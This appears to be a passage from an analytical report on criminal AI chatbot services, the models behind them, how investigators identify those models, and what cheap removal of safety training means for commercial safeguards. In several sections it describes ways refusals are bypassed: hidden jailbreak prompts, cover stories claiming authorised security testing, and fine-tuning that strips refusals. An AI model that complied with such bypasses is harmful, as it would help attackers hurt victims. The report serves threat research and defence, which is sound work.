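The operator of DIG AI, another chatbot advertised on criminal marketplaces, says in an announcement quoted in Help Net Security's *DIG AI* that the service uses "ChatGPT Turbo", presumably one of OpenAI's Turbo models. Sellers usually hide that they rent a company's model, which makes his statement a little more believable, but he may also have used the famous name to attract customers.

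Luciferus is the recent service most likely to depend on removed safety training. Sophos found it advertised on a hacking forum on 24 August 2026 (Markovic, 2026, *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*). The seller presents it as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude and says it runs on his own model with 120 billion parameters, a claim Sophos could not verify. Sophos researchers think, with low confidence, that it uses Qwen, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. They asked the cheapest version for a simple program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer, and it supplied the code, which they did not run.

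The forum advertisement lists subscriptions at $35, $55 and $75 a month, while the service's own website lists prices from $22 to $47.14. Either set of prices could support a real open-weight service, so the seller's story is financially plausible whoever made the model. A model with 120 billion parameters barely fits on a single H200 chip. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, 42 customers paying $35 a month would cover the rent.

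The table lists the 17 services, with each dated by its first known advertisement or, where that is unknown, by the first report of it.

| Service | Date | Price | Model claimed | Model found | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGPT and MakerGPT | April 2023 | 10 forum tokens each | Not given | Jailbreak prompts, apparently for ChatGPT | Strong for the prompts, weaker for the model |
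| XXXGPT | July 2023 | $90 a month | Not given | GPT-3.5 | Strong: listed on its hosting page |
| WolfGPT | July 2023 | $150 | Not given | Davinci-002 | Strong: source code |
| Evil-GPT | August 2023 | $10 | Not given | Davinci-003 | Strong: source code |
| BadGPT | August 2023 | $120 a month | Not given | GPT-3.5 | Fairly strong: network traffic |
| EscapeGPT | August 2023 | $64.98 a month | Not given | GPT-3.5 | Moderate: traffic and style of answers |
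| DarkGPT | 2023 | $0.78 for 50 messages | Davinci-003 | Davinci-003 | Moderate: seller's claim and style of answers |
| FreedomGPT | 2023 | $10 for 100 messages | An uncensored model called Liberty | Uncensored Llama 2 | Moderate: download link and style of answers |
| WormGPT variant | October 2024 | Typically €60–100 a month | Not given | Mixtral | Moderate: one company's analysis |
| Xanthorox | October 2024 | $300 a month | Own models on own servers | Gemini and other commercial models | Strong: Google confirmed its part |
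| WormGPT variant | February 2025 | Typically €60–100 a month | Not given | Grok | Moderate: one company's analysis |
| KawaiiGPT | November 2025 | Free | Not given | DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi K2 | Fairly strong: code is public |
| Nytheon AI | Not given | Not given | Not given | Several open-weight models | Moderate: one company's analysis |
| DIG AI | Not given | Not given | "ChatGPT Turbo" | None confirmed | Weak: seller's word |
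| Kriminal | July 2026 | Free to $99 a month | Own model | Grok, with others for some tasks | Fairly strong: website code and chatbot's answer |
| Luciferus | August 2026 | $22–75 a month | Own model, 120 billion parameters | Possibly Qwen | Weak: low-confidence judgement |

Twelve of the 17 services relied mainly on closed models, if DIG AI's operator is telling the truth. KawaiiGPT mixes closed and open-weight models. The other four ran on open-weight models. Two of them, the Mixtral version of WormGPT and Nytheon AI, used hidden instructions to get around refusals. The other two were FreedomGPT and, if Sophos is right, Luciferus.

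### How to identify a hidden model

A seller has reason to hide which model he uses, because the model's developer could cut him off and his customers could go to the developer directly. Investigators therefore have to infer the model from clues that vary widely in quality.

Source code is among the best evidence of which model a criminal service uses. Buyers of Evil-GPT and WolfGPT received programs that openly called an OpenAI model. A website's code is slightly weaker evidence because it runs in the visitor's browser, and the operator's server may send the prompt somewhere else. Network traffic has the same limit, since an investigator can see a request reach the operator's server but usually cannot follow it from there. For this reason, Lin and colleagues could not settle three of their nine cases by this method.

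For those three services, they used writing style to identify the model. They collected 15,114 answers from six candidate models and trained a program to recognise which model had written each one. It misidentified the model for about 13% of test answers. The program can only choose among those six candidates, so it will give a wrong answer for any service that runs on a different model. Its results for these three services agreed with the other clues.

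Asking a chatbot which model it runs on is easy but unreliable. The operator can instruct it to give any name, and models also misidentify themselves without being told to, since their training data may include text from other chatbots. Kriminal's chatbot claimed to be Grok 4, but the website's code listed only versions of Grok 3, so the two clues agree on the company but not on the model. The clues aren't fully independent, because Kriminal's operators control both, though the operators had no obvious reason to plant evidence that contradicted their advertising.

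Sancho and colleagues inferred that Xanthorox used version 1.0 of Gemini Pro, based on the chatbot's own description of how much text it could handle at once. Google's statement confirms that the model was Google's, but not which version it was.

Hidden instructions can mislead investigators too. A jailbreak in them suggests that the model still has refusals, but it doesn't show who is hosting the model. Sancho and colleagues asked why a developer who ran his own model would need to jailbreak it, and in this case the question led to the right answer. But someone who downloads an ordinary open-weight model and leaves its safety training in place also needs a jailbreak, as the sellers of the Mixtral chatbot did.

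The best evidence comes from the company that supplies the model, because it can check its own records. Google did so for Xanthorox. There is no such confirmation for Kriminal, and SiliconANGLE reported that xAI had not said publicly whether it had acted against the accounts involved.

No company can provide this evidence for a model that a seller runs on his own machine. Investigators may be able to prove that a service uses Gemini, but for a private copy of Qwen they will often get no further than Sophos did with Luciferus. A list of well-documented cases will therefore overstate the share of wrappers, even if the researchers made no mistakes.

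### Is the trade moving to open-weight models?

Ciancaglini and Sancho concluded at the end of 2025 that reselling jailbroken access to commercial models was still the dominant business. They had seen no convincing example of a criminal group running its own model on its own machines. They also noted that the market had settled around a few established sellers, after a period when new brands appeared every week.

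ThreatDown examined several criminal AI services, including Kriminal, Xanthorox, DadGPT and a current WormGPT, for *Guardrail-Free AI Has Gone Mainstream, Fueling a New Era of Cybercrime* (July 2026), and found that they mostly repackaged legitimate models. Some of the suppliers it lists, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, also publish open weights, so renting from a legitimate company doesn't always mean renting a closed model.

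However, the only numerical estimate found so far is that about 70% of the uncensored models on offer are open-weight models fine-tuned to produce malicious content, and about 30% are public models with a jailbreak built in. The estimate comes from *Dark AI* (2026), for which the Russian security company BI.ZONE studied more than 7,400 posts about AI on underground forums. Prices range from zero to $990 a month.

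If that is right, removed safety training is much more important to the trade than the 17 cases suggest. But BI.ZONE doesn't explain how its analysts identified the models, or how many products the percentages cover. If they relied on advertisements, the 70% would include products like Xanthorox, whose developer claimed to have his own model while using Google's. The "solutions" may also include free downloads as well as paid services. Of the posts themselves, though, more than 77% were about getting around the restrictions of public models, and 22% were about uncensored models.

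ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* gives better reasons to expect a shift. The security company found forum users complaining that commercial models had become harder to jailbreak, recommending uncensored open-weight models to one another, and keeping ranked lists of them. The users knew these models were weaker than the best commercial ones, but valued being able to run them privately and without interruptions.

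Forum users' preference may not have changed what sellers offer, and people who run their own models don't need a seller. ReliaQuest found a copy of WormGPT on sale for $15 or $50 a month, well below most subscription prices in 2023. Competition from free models may be one reason. Legal businesses also compete with criminal sellers. Certo's *Unleashed AI* describes an ordinary chatbot company that users of hacking forums recommend and that charges $18 a month for a choice of open-weight models with few restrictions.

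Other offenders try to buy or sell access to commercial models. ReliaQuest saw a seller offering accounts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for vetted security teams, which give approved users fewer restrictions. The price started at $140 and rose to $600. ReliaQuest couldn't confirm that the accounts were real, but several forum members wanted one, and one member said he had already paid $500. People would hardly pay that much if a free uncensored model worked as well. Sophos has also seen sellers offering access keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.

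The largest count of open-weight supply comes from ThreatDown, whose researchers searched Hugging Face on 4 July 2026 and found 6,644 different models with names that advertised the removal of safeguards. They reached that figure after merging duplicates among 15,865 uploads. Stokel-Walker's unsourced total of more than 6,500 may well come from this count. The models had been downloaded more than 22 million times in 30 days. Sellers of criminal services have plenty of these models to choose from, but the count doesn't show how many sellers use one.

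Lin looked for that connection in the 2025 follow-up to the Malla study. The researchers collected 188 web applications that seemed to offer uncensored text and identified the models behind 65 of them. Of those 65, 52 offered at least one open-weight uncensored model, although most of the 52 also offered closed or ordinary models. This is weak evidence of a move away from wrappers, because the team had searched for words such as "uncensored" and used directories of erotic chatbots, so a high share was to be expected. Erotic role-play was the most common use, at 37 applications, and only ten offered help with hacking or malicious code.

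The same study found 32 relevant listings on three underground forums. Twenty promoted applications, including some that named GPT-J as their model, and the other 12 were do-it-yourself guides.

Lin also counts models as uncensored if they never had safety training. The most downloaded model in the study, with almost 20 million downloads, is a Mistral base model released without safeguards. Someone who builds a criminal service on it needs open weights but, like WormGPT's maker, doesn't need to remove any safety training. Customers also can't rely on an uncensored model to answer every harmful request. When the researchers sent 55 harmful requests to each of 84 uncensored models, the models answered 69% on average, compared with 23% for 22 ordinary models.

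Nearly all the later evidence comes from companies that sell security products, and their findings suit those products fairly well. Sancho and colleagues' article on Xanthorox recommends a Trend Micro filter that AI providers can use to detect malicious prompts, which is useful only when criminals go through a provider. ThreatDown, which monitors customers' computers for attacks, stresses in its announcement that AI providers can't observe the use of downloaded models. Google has an interest in showing that it catches people who misuse Gemini. These interests don't make the findings false, and Google's confirmation did not make its safeguards look good. Repeating the Malla study's purchases with the services of 2026 would be the best way to settle the disagreement, but no independent team has done so.

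On present evidence, Ciancaglini and Sancho were probably right about the services of 2025. Nobody has shown that sellers have since shifted from jailbroken commercial models toward open-weight ones, though better open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 give them more reason to.

For existing wrappers, open-weight models may be most useful as a backup. When OpenAI retired the Davinci models in 2024, Evil-GPT, DarkGPT and WolfGPT disappeared with them. Kriminal already sends some of its work to Llama 3.3. If xAI closed its accounts, the operators could send the rest to an open-weight model, and many customers might not notice.

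## How many offenders use these services, and with what effect

WormGPT, the best-known criminal LLM service, seems to have had a few hundred customers at most. Many more people download uncensored models, but nobody knows how many of these people are criminals. In one well-documented attack with an uncensored model, the attacker copied the records of over 1,300 users. These numbers are small for a mass market, but a careful offender would not appear in this evidence.

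### Counting customers

WormGPT's maker claimed about 200 paying customers, but a seller may overstate that number to look popular or understate it to look harmless. The 84 payments that Lin and colleagues traced are better evidence, because cryptocurrency transactions are public and the seller can't edit them. However, the seller may have had other addresses, and anyone who renewed a monthly plan would have paid more than once. Together, the figures suggest the business had between a few dozen and a few hundred customers.

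Neither figure shows that the customers committed a crime with the chatbot, or even used it much. Renewal figures would be more informative, since few people pay a second time for a tool that doesn't work.

Researchers can measure the supply of free models. ThreatDown's *Cybercrime in the age of AI* (2026) counts new models published on Hugging Face each month under labels such as "uncensored". The number rose from 672 in the last quarter of 2025 to 1,994 in the second quarter of 2026. ThreatDown thinks a criminal who compares a chatbot at $50 a week with a free model that runs offline "has an easy decision". That overlooks the work of setting up the model. If ThreatDown is right, though, criminal services should lose customers as the number of free models grows.

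Two other security companies, SentinelOne and Censys, spent 293 days studying open-weight models running on internet-accessible machines. According to a Reuters story reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, there were thousands of these installations, and in hundreds of cases someone had explicitly removed the guardrails. The Reuters story mentions only "potentially illicit" uses, although OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026), an AI-generated summary, states that hackers are exploiting thousands of models for crime. An exposed model without guardrails might belong to a scammer, a hobbyist or a careless security tester.

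The table grades the main figures by the kind of evidence behind them.

| Figure | What it counts | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| About 200 WormGPT customers, 2023 | People who paid | Seller's claim |
| 84 payments worth $28,325, 2023 | Payments to two addresses linked to WormGPT | Measured transactions |
| 147 investors and over $3 million for a WormGPT imitation | Money to build a model | Seller's claim, which researchers doubt |
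| $500 for an account meant for vetted security teams | One purchase | Buyer's claim |
| More than 7,400 forum posts | Posts about AI | Count of mentions |
| Hundreds of exposed models without guardrails | Installations | Measured, but the owners are unknown |
| 22 million downloads in 30 days | Downloads of models labelled uncensored | Measured, but the users are unknown |

### Why forum posts are a poor measure of use

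Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports that AI has become a prominent subject on criminal forums, where new channels about it keep opening. More discussion doesn't necessarily mean more use. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, established forum members discussed what it might do, although almost none of them could use it.

Sellers add to the count because AI is a useful selling point. Sophos found one seller promoting an updated version of a well-known hacking program that could now connect to Claude, which mainly made the program more convenient. Another was offering $50 for AI tools that forum members built and shared. Sophos has not validated these sellers' claims about their products.

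The roughly 1,600 posts about uncensored models in BI.ZONE's study also don't show how many people use such models. Fifty people could have written all the posts, and the count includes complaints that a model is useless.

The count can also be too low. Sophos suspects that some offenders experiment without posting about it, and people may stop discussing a tool once it becomes routine.

Offers of money are better evidence than opinions. ReliaQuest found a forum user who wanted to hire someone to build an AI call centre and received many offers to do the work. A developer in another thread quoted $1,500 to over $8,000 for custom AI products. Sophos has seen more of these recruitment posts since January 2026, including one for a specialist in prompting OpenAI's models. Some offenders evidently expect AI to earn them more than it costs, though they don't necessarily need an uncensored model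 for that.

### What Check Point found in early 2026

Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) explains why many criminals talk about running their own "self-hosted" models but few seem to manage it. The security company's researchers found forum members of all skill levels exploring such models to avoid content filters and account bans, and to keep their work private. Some had installed uncensored models and asked them for long lists of things, including ransomware, phishing kits and programs that record what a victim types.

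More established criminals were weighing costs and benefits, asking what hardware they would need, whether the model's answers would be reliable, and whether AI-written malware could get past current security software. Forum members estimated that a local unrestricted model would cost $5,000 to $50,000, depending on how well it had to perform, and would take three to twelve months to train. They admitted that these models "hallucinate a lot", or make things up, unless someone invests heavily in them.

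Those estimates are far higher than the few dollars it costs to remove a small model's refusals. They probably include buying hardware and training a model for criminal work, neither of which a person needs to try a free download. The gap suggests that some would-be users don't know what is already available. It also shows that they want a model that performs well, which removing refusals doesn't provide.

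Most of the advice members gave one another covered basic adjustments. They talked about fine-tuning, but hardly anyone seemed to be doing it. One active seller of hacking tools concluded that running a model locally was currently "more of a burden than something productive". He still found commercial models useful, although their restrictions were increasing. He may have had a commercial reason to discourage customers from making their own tools, but other members described the same problems.

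A test by the developers of a legitimate security program supports him. Commercial models consistently wrote exploit code that compiled, at about three cents per software flaw, while the developers marked the code from locally run models as "often broken". The commercial models included GPT-4, which was old by 2026, so the test may not reflect the current gap.

A few people who ran local models offered to produce forbidden answers for others, which is the simplest form of criminal LLM service. Check Point Research isn't sure these offers will grow into lasting businesses, because earlier criminal chatbots mostly failed to deliver what their sellers promised.

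The study illustrates its findings with selected posts and doesn't count how many people tried a local model, gave up or succeeded. It also warns that capable criminals leave far fewer traces on forums than beginners do. In January, Check Point had reported on VoidLink, a sophisticated malware framework that its researchers first took for months of work by a team. Nothing in the finished malware showed that one person had produced its more than 88,000 lines of code in under a week with the help of AI. The researchers learned this from files that the developer had accidentally exposed.

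VoidLink shows that silence on the forums doesn't prove that nobody is using AI. But its developer used a paid commercial coding tool from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, and didn't need an uncensored model.

### Have newer models changed this?

The complaints Check Point collected were partly about old models. Both uncensored models named in the study date from 2023, and GLM-5.2 was still months from release.

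ReliaQuest's review is more recent, since some of the posts it covers mention Fable 5, a Claude model that Anthropic launched in June 2026. Branded criminal chatbots come up less often in these posts than in earlier ones. The review describes a shift in preference toward uncensored open-weight models, which seems to result more from tighter restrictions on commercial models than from improvements in open-weight ones.

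Many of the posts in Sophos' study date from March and April 2026, soon after Check Point's. At that time, only a limited number of offenders had added generative AI to their tools for deceiving people. Others asked for help with basic setup, doubted that AI was any good, or worried that it would take their malware-writing work.

GLM-5.3 should resolve the complaint about quality for anyone who can run it, but it increases the burden of running a model. At the rents calculated earlier for eight chips, $5,000 would run it for less than two weeks and $50,000 for about four months. A newer small model is a more realistic improvement for most offenders, especially for fraud, and costs little or nothing to try.

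Neither company measured how many people changed models or whether they committed more crimes afterwards. The evidence shows little more than that forum users in mid-2026 were keener on uncensored models than the users in Check Point's study were.

### What the FBI counts as AI-related

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in 2025. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 22,364 such complaints, with losses of $893,346,472. IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints in all, with losses of $20.877 billion, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. AI-related complaints therefore made up 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of losses.

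The FBI classes a complaint as AI-related if it refers to artificial intelligence. The figure can therefore include scams that didn't use AI, such as a fake investment in an "AI trading system" whose promoter wrote every message by hand. It also leaves out cases where the victim never realised that a chatbot was writing to them.

| AI-related complaints, 2025 | Number | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
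| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 626 | $19.0 million |
| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | $10.3 million |
| Data breach | 60 | $4.3 million |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million |
| Malware | 42 | $1.2 million |
| Ransomware | 16 | $0 |
| All AI-related complaints | 22,364 | $893.3 million |

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the losses. The FBI describes scammers who use AI to generate thousands of conversations, each of which looks different to the victim. It also describes fake videos and voices of celebrities, which come from other kinds of AI. Business email compromise, in which a criminal impersonates a manager or supplier to obtain a payment, can involve a chatbot or a cloned voice. The FBI doesn't break the losses down by method or by model.

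Hacking accounts for less than 1% of the AI-related total, with 130 complaints and $6.3 million in losses from malware, ransomware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and data breaches combined. The reported ransomware loss of zero is misleading because some victims report no amount, others go directly to FBI field offices, and the FBI leaves out lost business and the cost of repairs. The published breakdown by crime is also incomplete, because its rows add up to only 13,496 complaints and $799 million.

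The FBI notes that investment scams of all kinds cost victims over $8 billion, and takes this as a sign that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. That may be true, but the total doesn't show it, because many of those scams may have involved no AI.

These figures can't be used to estimate the harm from criminal LLM services. They don't set an upper limit on it either, because they exclude cases where victims didn't notice that AI was used. They do suggest looking for the harm in fraud, which accounts for the overwhelming majority of the reported money, although most of the argument about uncensored models is about hacking.

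### Attacks traced to particular models

Investigators have traced at least one attack on real victims to an uncensored model. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, which examines the hackers' logs, describes a Spanish-speaking attacker who used an AI agent to look for flaws in small applications that run inside Telegram. The first model refused to help, and the attacker spent a long time trying to persuade it. An uncensored model then did the work quickly. The agent copied one application's database, which listed over 1,300 users and held several hundred cryptocurrency wallet records, and prepared a withdrawal. Cisco Talos doesn't say how much money was stolen, if any.

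This is unusually direct evidence that removing refusals can matter, because one person tried the same task with both kinds of model. But it is a single case. Most of the other hackers in the logs got past a model's refusals just by claiming they were allowed to do the work, so this attacker might have succeeded with another commercial model.

The logs also show that an AI-assisted attempt can fall far short of actual harm. One operator, who understood little about programming, had a model write a tool for flooding websites with traffic and apparently controlled nearly 2,000 hijacked televisions. He then struggled to maintain the tool when the model's replies began to include objections. Another had a model try about 1.9 million passwords on a website, and none worked. Cisco Talos concludes that a hacker's existing skill largely determines how much AI helps.

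The larger attacks that came to light in October 2026 give less reason to fear uncensored models. CrowdStrike studied four hacking groups that had been active between May and August. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), a summary of a WIRED report, the groups mostly used Claude, along with open-weight DeepSeek models. One group broke into at least 15 organisations in an attack on Argentine health care. All four had to get around the models' safeguards, often by claiming to be doing authorised security tests, which they wouldn't have needed to do with a properly uncensored model.

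Ransomware affiliates, who carry out attacks with a gang's software for a share of the ransom, used AI agents against an estimated 62 organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026). Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes a single operator who directed 12 agents at organisations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services. These target counts don't show how many attacks succeeded, or whether anyone had removed a model's refusals.

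The same caution applies to the general rise in attacks. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that experts blame new models. CrowdStrike expects low-skilled hackers to become much more dangerous within a year, according to *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026). Both the experts and CrowdStrike may be right even if removing safety training has played little part. Lambert mentions the suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October, but warns that the industry has been losing money to hackers for so long that it is a poor indicator of new harm.

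Most reported attacks can't settle the question because nobody has named the model used. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list last updated on 17 November, contains 289 reported attacks since 2023 in which the use of AI is stated or credibly suspected. In 170 of them, the model is unnamed. The number of attacks rose from 80 in 2025 to 177 in the first ten and a half months of 2026, but the list's makers stress that they count only published reports, which depend on what people noticed and wrote up.

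Even an investigator who learns that an attacker used DeepSeek may not know whether it was the original model or a modified copy.

### Telling little use from hidden use

A company that runs a closed model can search its records for criminal use. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes state-sponsored groups, spyware sellers and financially motivated criminals who misused Claude. Anthropic selected the most notable cases, so they don't show what is typical. No developer can publish a similar report about copies of a model that people run privately. Victims can't identify the model either, since a phishing email looks much the same whichever model wrote it.

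Offenders who use a model privately still leave files on their own machines. Cisco Talos could reconstruct the Telegram attack because the attacker's agent saved notes. The four groups CrowdStrike described had left their systems open on the web, and OALABS got its evidence from the hacker's own computer. Such accidents can expose a private model as easily as a commercial one, so if most hackers had moved to uncensored models, investigators should be finding those models more often than they do.

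That is a reasonable argument for "little use" among hackers, although the Cisco Talos logs are skewed toward commercial tools, and a hacker careful enough to run a private model may also be careful enough not to leave a server open. The argument is even weaker for fraud, because a scammer who only needs help with messages doesn't need an attack server.

Better evidence would have to come from offenders whom investigators found for some other reason. The two explanations predict different results:

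| Evidence | If few offenders use uncensored models | If many use them unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Computers that police seize in ordinary fraud and hacking cases | Few contain uncensored models | Many contain them, with recent criminal prompts |
| Customer records from a seized criminal LLM service | Few renewals and little activity | Many renewals and regular criminal use |
| Scam messages collected from victims | Few match the style of open-weight models | Many match it |

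Seized computers would be the most useful source, provided that police checked all of them for AI models and published how many had none. A service's customer records would identify its paying users but miss people who download free models. Messages supplied by victims could include text from both groups, but identifying a model by its style is error-prone, and style alone can't show whether someone had removed the model's refusals.

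To measure harm, investigators would also need to know when offenders started using an uncensored model. Suppose police seized the accounts of a fraud gang that had started using one halfway through the year. They could compare the gang's victims and income before and after, then do the same for similar gangs that used commercial chatbots or no AI. A large rise in only the first gang's figures would be strong evidence that uncensored models increase fraud. If all the gangs' incomes rose together, the cause would more likely be something else, such as a new way of moving money or a better list of victims.

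## What cheap removal means for commercial safeguards

An offender who switches from a closed model to a private copy of an open-weight one avoids filters, account bans and identity checks. The open-weight model may be trained to refuse harmful requests, but he can remove that training or download a copy from someone who already has. However, his model will be several months behind the best closed ones, and he has to find a machine that can run it. Commercial safeguards can therefore still hinder crimes that need the newest models, such as advanced hacking, but they do much less against crimes that an old model can help with, such as phishing.

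### Which safeguards come with the weights

CAISI calls the refusals a model learns in training "model-level" safeguards, as distinct from the system-level safeguards around the model. Two Anthropic products show how much system-level safeguards can matter. According to Baptista and Chen, Mythos is a version of Claude Fable 5 that lacks the cybersecurity safeguards and is available only to vetted organisations. The public gets Fable 5 with classifiers, which Anthropic describes as AI systems that accompany the model and block dangerous or potentially dangerous cybersecurity uses.

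The table shows what happens to each safeguard when an offender switches.

| Safeguard | Closed model | Open-weight model on a hosting company's servers | Private copy of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals learned in training | Present | Usually present | Present until someone removes them |
| Filters on prompts and answers | The developer decides | The host decides | None |
| Identity checks | Some developers require them | The host decides | None, though a company that rents out chips may ask |
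| Account bans | The developer can ban users | The host can ban users | None |
| Records of prompts | The developer can keep them | The host can keep them | Only on machines the user controls |
| Withdrawal of the model | Possible at any time | The host can stop offering it | Impossible |

Only offenders who run a private copy of a model avoid every safeguard outside the model. Those who use an open-weight model through a hosting company are subject to the host's rules instead of the developer's, and the host's may be looser or stricter. This applies to KawaiiGPT's users when the service passes their prompts to DeepSeek or Kimi K2.

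Developers sometimes withdraw closed models. In June 2026, Anthropic abruptly suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a US government export control directive, according to the South China Morning Post. It later restored Fable 5 worldwide. A suspension cuts off honest customers along with offenders, and some of them will look for a replacement that nobody can switch off. Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 shortly after Anthropic suspended its models.

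### Anthropic's comparison with Claude

Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models. They conclude that GLM-5.3's lax safeguards significantly increase the hacking abilities available to malicious users.

Anthropic used three techniques on GLM-5.3, but Vonk points out that an attacker can't attempt two of them through Claude's developer interface. One needs a control that the interface doesn't offer, and the other needs the weights. Only the third, a cover story in which the tester claims to be running an authorised security exercise, tested both models in the same way. GLM-5.3 complied in 32 of 50 attempts (64%), while Claude refused.

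Keeping the weights secret protects Claude's safeguards from the other two techniques. That is a real advantage, but it doesn't show that Claude's training would hold up better if an attacker had the weights. Claude also presumably had system-level safeguards, whereas a private copy of GLM-5.3 has only its training. Comparing them this way is right for an offender choosing between the two products, but it is weaker evidence of which company trained its model better.

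The same caution applies to CAISI's safeguard tests of GLM-5.2. CAISI tested the public versions of American models, including any filters their developers had set up, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. It warns that Z.ai's online service might have given different results.

A model that refuses every request in a small test may still comply sometimes. If Anthropic tried the cover story 50 times on Claude as well, and Claude refused every time, the cover story's true success rate could still be as high as about 6%. At that rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 46% chance of succeeding at least once, though each attempt would give Anthropic another chance to notice him and close his account.

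Hackers outside the laboratory have had more success. The man in the OALABS case got help from Opus 4.5 by presenting his break-ins as authorised testing. The four groups that CrowdStrike studied mostly used Claude and often told a similar story. Their success shows that a cover story can work on Claude models in practice. It doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because these hackers could spread their work over many sessions and at least one used an older model.

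Anthropic is judging a competitor, Z.ai. Vonk notes that Anthropic's study leaves out Z.ai's two-week delay and ends by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. That request could be sincere and still suit Anthropic. American developers have a broader interest in the outcome. Lawfare cites an unnamed source close to the Trump administration who claims that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months.

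Researchers without a rival product have found similar weaknesses in another Chinese model. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that low-skilled attackers could bypass DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time. GLM-5.2 did better. CAISI considered it moderately robust against public jailbreaks, but that robustness disappears once someone removes the model's refusals.

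Counting successful bypasses gives each one equal weight, although one that produces a phishing email does much less damage than one that produces a working exploit. Anthropic and its Glasswing partners have drafted a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Using such a scale for both companies' models would measure the danger better than a percentage does.

### Altering a closed model through its developer

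Secret weights don't entirely prevent customers from altering a closed model, because some developers sell fine-tuning as a service. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, used OpenAI's service to remove most of the refusals of GPT-4, then the most capable model available. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

On 59 requests that broke OpenAI's rules, the original GPT-4 gave a useful answer to four (6.8%) and the fine-tuned version to 56 (94.9%). Fine-tuning hardly changed the model's scores on ordinary exams. On a further 16 requests, chosen to be more complex and potentially more dangerous, the fine-tuned model answered ten immediately and the other six after more persuasion, so fine-tuning had not removed every refusal.

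Zhan and colleagues estimated that someone else could repeat the work for under $245. Training accounted for about $63 of that, and preparing the examples for the rest. They extrapolated the training figure from the price for GPT-3.5 because OpenAI didn't yet sell GPT-4 fine-tuning to the public.

The total is close to the $200 that Lermen and colleagues spent on Llama 2 in the same year, but a criminal would get less for the money. OpenAI still held the weights of the altered GPT-4, so he could sell access through a wrapper until OpenAI noticed, but he couldn't put a copy online for others to download. Anyone else who wanted their own version would have had to repeat the work and get past OpenAI's checks. A defence that stops most attempts is therefore useful here, whereas with open weights a single success can supply everyone.

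Zhan and colleagues did the work with OpenAI, which responded by filtering certain harmful prompts. That made the method harder to use, but the team's own examples still passed. A developer can change its checks after every attack, so a price from 2023 is a poor guide to 2026, and an offender doesn't know in advance what an attempt will cost or whether it will work.

A developer can check a customer's training examples before accepting them, test the finished model before the customer uses it, and monitor the customer's prompts afterwards. Inspecting the examples is probably the easiest check to evade, since harmless-looking examples can still change how a model behaves. If testing shows that the customer's version answers requests the original refused, the developer can withhold it, regardless of how the examples looked.

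The criminal seller behind Xanthorox may have used such a service, if Sancho and colleagues are right that Xanthorox ran partly on a fine-tuned Gemini. Google confirmed only that Xanthorox used its models. Xanthorox still needed a jailbreak, so any fine-tuning had apparently left some refusals in place.

### When an uncensored model is good enough

If an uncensored model can do everything an offender wants, the safeguards on Claude or ChatGPT no longer hinder him but still inconvenience honest customers. Uren made a version of this argument in Lawfare.

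How much commercial safeguards matter depends on the crime. They matter most for tasks that the best closed models can do and uncensored models can't. This group of tasks shrinks as open-weight models improve and grows as closed models gain new abilities. It would be empty only if open-weight models became as capable as the best closed ones.

Commercial safeguards have long been unable to keep fluent phishing emails out of scammers' reach. A filter on a commercial model can still stop a scammer who doesn't know about alternatives, such as models with their safety training removed, and a ban can interrupt one who does.

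Safeguards on closed models still matter for advanced hacking, where the best closed models outperform open-weight ones, though that lead can shrink quickly. In July 2026, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the American and British institutes tested Kimi K3 on the 41 flaws in ExploitBench. It never managed to run code of its choosing, the most severe outcome, while the most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so for an average of 20 flaws. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 the following month, and in Anthropic's tests that model built a complete exploit in about one attempt in eight. The two tests weren't identical, but an assessment of open-weight models based on Kimi K3 would have been out of date within weeks.

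Closed models also kept their lead in other subjects. In October, the top eight models on a leaderboard run by the firm Artificial Analysis were all closed, and open models were a few months behind, according to Newsroom America's article on the GLM-5.3 dispute (2026).

Criminals still pay for jailbroken or stolen access to commercial models, although thousands of uncensored models are free, which suggests that the difference matters to them. Some buyers may just find a chat window easier than installing a model, but that also helps commercial safeguards, because offenders who can't or won't run their own models depend on someone else's servers, where a company can monitor them.

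Account bans do the most damage when they hit a seller. An individual fraudster can open another account or buy a stolen one, but a wrapper's operator loses every customer at once if his supplier finds him, and he may have to refund them or start again under a new name. He can reduce this risk by keeping a cheap uncensored model in reserve, as Kriminal's operators could with Llama 3.3. If he had to switch to it, he would be selling a weaker product or paying for a large machine.

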